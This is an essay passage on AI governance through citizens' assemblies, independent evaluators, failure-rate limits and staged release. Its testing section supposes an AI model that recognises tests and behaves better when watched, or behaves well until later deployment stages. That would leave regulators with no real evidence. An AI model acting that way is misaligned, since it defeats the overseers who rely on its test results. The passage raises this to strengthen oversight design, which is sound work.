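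It is hard to tell which game the governments are playing. According to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), Amodei thinks democratic countries can slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows. This suggests he would slow down further if he could trust China to do the same, which fits a stag hunt. But Eunews also notes that Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as exaggerated. A president who believes that has little reason to give up a lead, even if he is certain that China will slow down. Evidence about the danger would probably do more to change his mind than evidence about China.

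If the AI race is a stag hunt, Landemore and Tang think the countries need a way to verify that everyone keeps to the agreed pace, and a witness whom all sides believe. They want the witness to be a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of companies and governments. Independence would be an advantage, since China and the United States are unlikely to believe each other's inspectors.

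Randomly chosen assembly members cannot tell whether a data centre is secretly training a model. They would need inspectors, and both governments would have to let the inspectors in. Members from countries that punish dissent might also be afraid to accuse their own government, though a secret ballot would help. The assembly could usefully vouch for how the inspectors had worked, but it could not replace them.

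A global citizens' assembly on AI would take time to build. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, but that it would focus first on climate. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to include citizens in international AI governance, was still designing a toolkit for local assemblies in September 2026.

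### Evaluators inside the companies

Specialists could start checking much sooner. In his September essay, Amodei proposed as a first step that AI companies admit independent evaluators and give them the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI soon did the same. Evaluators who are always present could examine models a company keeps for internal use and notice problems as they develop, which METR's researchers could not do in a six-day visit by invitation.

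Independent evaluators might resist pressure that employees find difficult to resist. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, told reporters that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its rivals. Eunews reports that he worried the race itself pushes teams to skip steps in oversight. An evaluator whose pay doesn't depend on a launch date has less reason to skip those steps.

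Landemore and Tang object that the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival has little reason to trust their conclusions. Voters have little reason to trust them either. The Cambridge ordinance suggests a remedy, since it had companies help pay for oversight without choosing who did it. Each university's safety committee had to include at least one community member from outside the institution, approved by a city board. When the council extended the rules to private companies, it made them share the cost of enforcement staff, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*.

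A legislature could arrange AI evaluation in the same way. Companies would pay into a fund, a public agency would appoint the evaluators and protect them from dismissal, and an assembly or the legislature would set the thresholds. This would make the evaluators more independent but would not give them better tests than the companies' staff have.

### One serious failure in 10,000 uses

Suppose a citizens' assembly decides that a model that does tasks on people's computers may have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure per use. The members define a serious failure as deleting or revealing data that the model had instructions to protect. Specialists then have to find out whether a model meets this limit.

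The obvious method is to run many trials. If a model's failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and the trials are independent, the probability that it gets through n of them without a failure is

$$(1-0.0001)^n$$

If the limit is one serious failure per 10,000 trials, a model at or above the limit has at most about a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a serious failure. If a model passes all 30,000, the regulator can in this sense be 95% confident that it meets the limit. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the number of trials needed is three divided by the limit.

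The test is hard to pass. Even a model with a tenth of the allowed failure rate would have a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. If a model fails once, the regulator needs about 47,000 trials in total, with no second failure, to reach the same confidence.

The limit may also allow more harm than the members intended. If people use the model a million times a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100 serious failures a day. If the members wanted no more than one a year on average, they would need a limit of 1 in 365 million, and the regulator would need more than a billion trials to check it. Anyone who asks an assembly to choose a rate should therefore tell its members how many failures each rate would mean in total.

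Thirty thousand trials may provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent trials would. If testers run 300 different tasks 100 times each, and the model always handles a given task the same way, they have only 300 independent trials. If the model never fails, the rule of three supports an upper limit of 1 in 100 on its failure rate.

A model that recognises tests causes the same loss of evidence. Suppose it fails only on tasks it does not recognise as tests, and it recognises 99% of the trials. Only about 300 of the 30,000 trials then provide evidence about its behaviour in use, and its real failure rate could be a hundred times the assembly's limit. If it recognised every trial, even three million trials would give the regulator no evidence about how it behaves in use.

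Real use can also differ from the trials. Suppose a tenth of people's tasks are of a kind the testers left out, and the model fails on one in 500 of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 1 in 5,000, twice the limit, and no number of trials on the other tasks would reveal it. People who deliberately try to make the model fail would do more damage, because they would keep giving it the kinds of tasks it fails on most often.

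OpenAI's simulated rerun of 54,218 staff tasks included more than enough trials to apply the rule of three. OpenAI's monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra about once in 1,600 tasks, so if each flag counted as a serious failure, Astra's failure rate would be about six times the assembly's limit. But a flagged task would not necessarily have harmed anyone, so whether Astra met the limit would depend on how the members had defined failure.

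### What an assembly can settle without a reliable test

Nobody on the assembly could repair these tests, but its members could still decide what should happen because the tests are unreliable.

They could put the burden of proof on the developer. In this example, the developer would have to show that the trials resemble real use and that the model did not behave better because it recognised that it was being tested. If the developer couldn't show both, the law would treat the model as over the limit, even after 30,000 trials without a failure.

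The members could also decide who may halt a system. In Cambridge, one official could close a laboratory. An assembly might give that power over AI systems to the head of a regulator and to the evaluators inside each company, so nobody would have to wait for a committee in an emergency. Mistaken halts become more likely if several people can each order one, but the assembly could limit the damage by making each halt expire after two weeks unless a panel confirmed it.

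When the evidence is poor, the assembly could allow a release in stages instead of banning it completely. It would decide how many serious failures to tolerate in each stage, and specialists would calculate how many uses that allows. If the evidence amounts to only 300 useful trials, the failure rate could be as high as 1 in 100, so an assembly willing to tolerate ten failures would allow 1,000 uses in the first stage. If those uses caused no serious failures, there would be 1,300 useful trials, and the second stage could allow about 4,300 uses.

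Staged deployment is suitable only when failures are limited and someone will notice them. If a failure would be catastrophic, even one may be too many, which would rule out a first stage. A model that can detect that it is being tested might also behave well until the later stages.

An assembly can decide in advance what happens if a regulator disappears. Under the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (1993), the last version of the NIH guidelines stays in force in the city if the NIH ever abolishes them. An AI law could similarly keep the last safety standards in force if a new government closed the agency that wrote them. The ordinance also treats a proposed amendment as approved if the city's commissioner does not act on it within sixty days. A more cautious city could have treated inaction as rejection, and choosing between the two rules requires no knowledge of genetics.

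### Who frames the options?

An assembly's members mostly choose among options that specialists describe to them, which gives the specialists considerable power. In Frazier's plan, AI experts in government and industry would write the council's training materials, and the developers could submit many of the constitutions. In the example above, an official who asked only about the failure rate per use might get approval for 100 failures a day without lying.

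Framing may have mattered in Cambridge too. George Church, a geneticist who worked on the research from the beginning, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate ignored bioterrorism and was almost all about accidental release. The topics Sullivan listed for the board included containment, monitoring, and accidents such as fires, but not deliberate misuse. The members could have raised misuse themselves but had no particular reason to think of it if none of their witnesses mentioned it.

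Organisers can reduce the problem by inviting experts who disagree and letting members call their own. Sullivan gave the board the power to hire consultants and ask the universities for information. Members should also be able to change the question. None of this will reveal a danger that no expert has noticed, but a minister or a company's directors would miss it too.

### What members cannot be told

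Some evidence about advanced AI has to stay secret. Publishing a demonstration that a model can help make a dangerous virus could help someone make one. Companies also want to protect trade secrets, and governments want to protect classified intelligence.

Secrecy is a smaller problem for setting limits than it seems. To decide how much risk of an epidemic to accept, members of an assembly need to know how likely and how deadly it would be, but not how to cause one. American courts sometimes give jurors a judge-approved summary of classified evidence. An assembly could similarly rely on summaries from a specialist who has seen the evidence and doesn't work for the company.

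Reviewing conduct is harder, because the organisation under review often decides what is secret. OpenAI, for example, could remove non-public information from METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. Members of an assembly could not tell whether a company had removed a passage to protect the public or to protect itself. An evaluator with full access could tell them which, if the company could not punish her for it.

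### Governments that ignore the result

Most assemblies only give advice. President Macron promised to pass on the French climate convention's proposals "without filter", but he rejected some, and others were weakened before they became law. In Ireland, after an assembly recommended changing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, the government held a referendum in 2018, and about two-thirds of voters voted to remove the ban. The referendum made the result binding and showed that the wider public agreed with it.

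Landemore doesn't expect her global constitution to bind anyone in that way. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the declaration and many signatories violate it, but governments and campaigners still cite it. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to chips or joint safety research. That threat would be weak against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

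An American assembly would also face a president who opposes binding rules. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Congress needs 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a veto. The Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so even if they all supported an assembly's proposal, they would need 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives. Wiblin thinks mandatory incident reports and "kill switches" might attract majorities that large. An assembly could propose either rule without being able to tell whether any particular model is aligned.

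The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises researchers for concentrating on randomly selected groups that deliberate for a limited time, and argues for more attention to lasting publics. An assembly disbands after it reports, whereas a party, trade union or campaign group can remind a government of the report for years and ask voters to punish it for doing nothing.

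The Cambridge board was also only advisory, but ignoring it would have been awkward. The riskier experiments had stopped until the city decided what to do, and the universities wanted to restart them. Meanwhile, researchers set up counters in the street to talk to residents and showed council representatives around their laboratories. A legislature that wanted an answer to an AI assembly's report could create the same incentive by keeping the largest training runs on hold until the government accepted the proposals or published its reasons for rejecting them.
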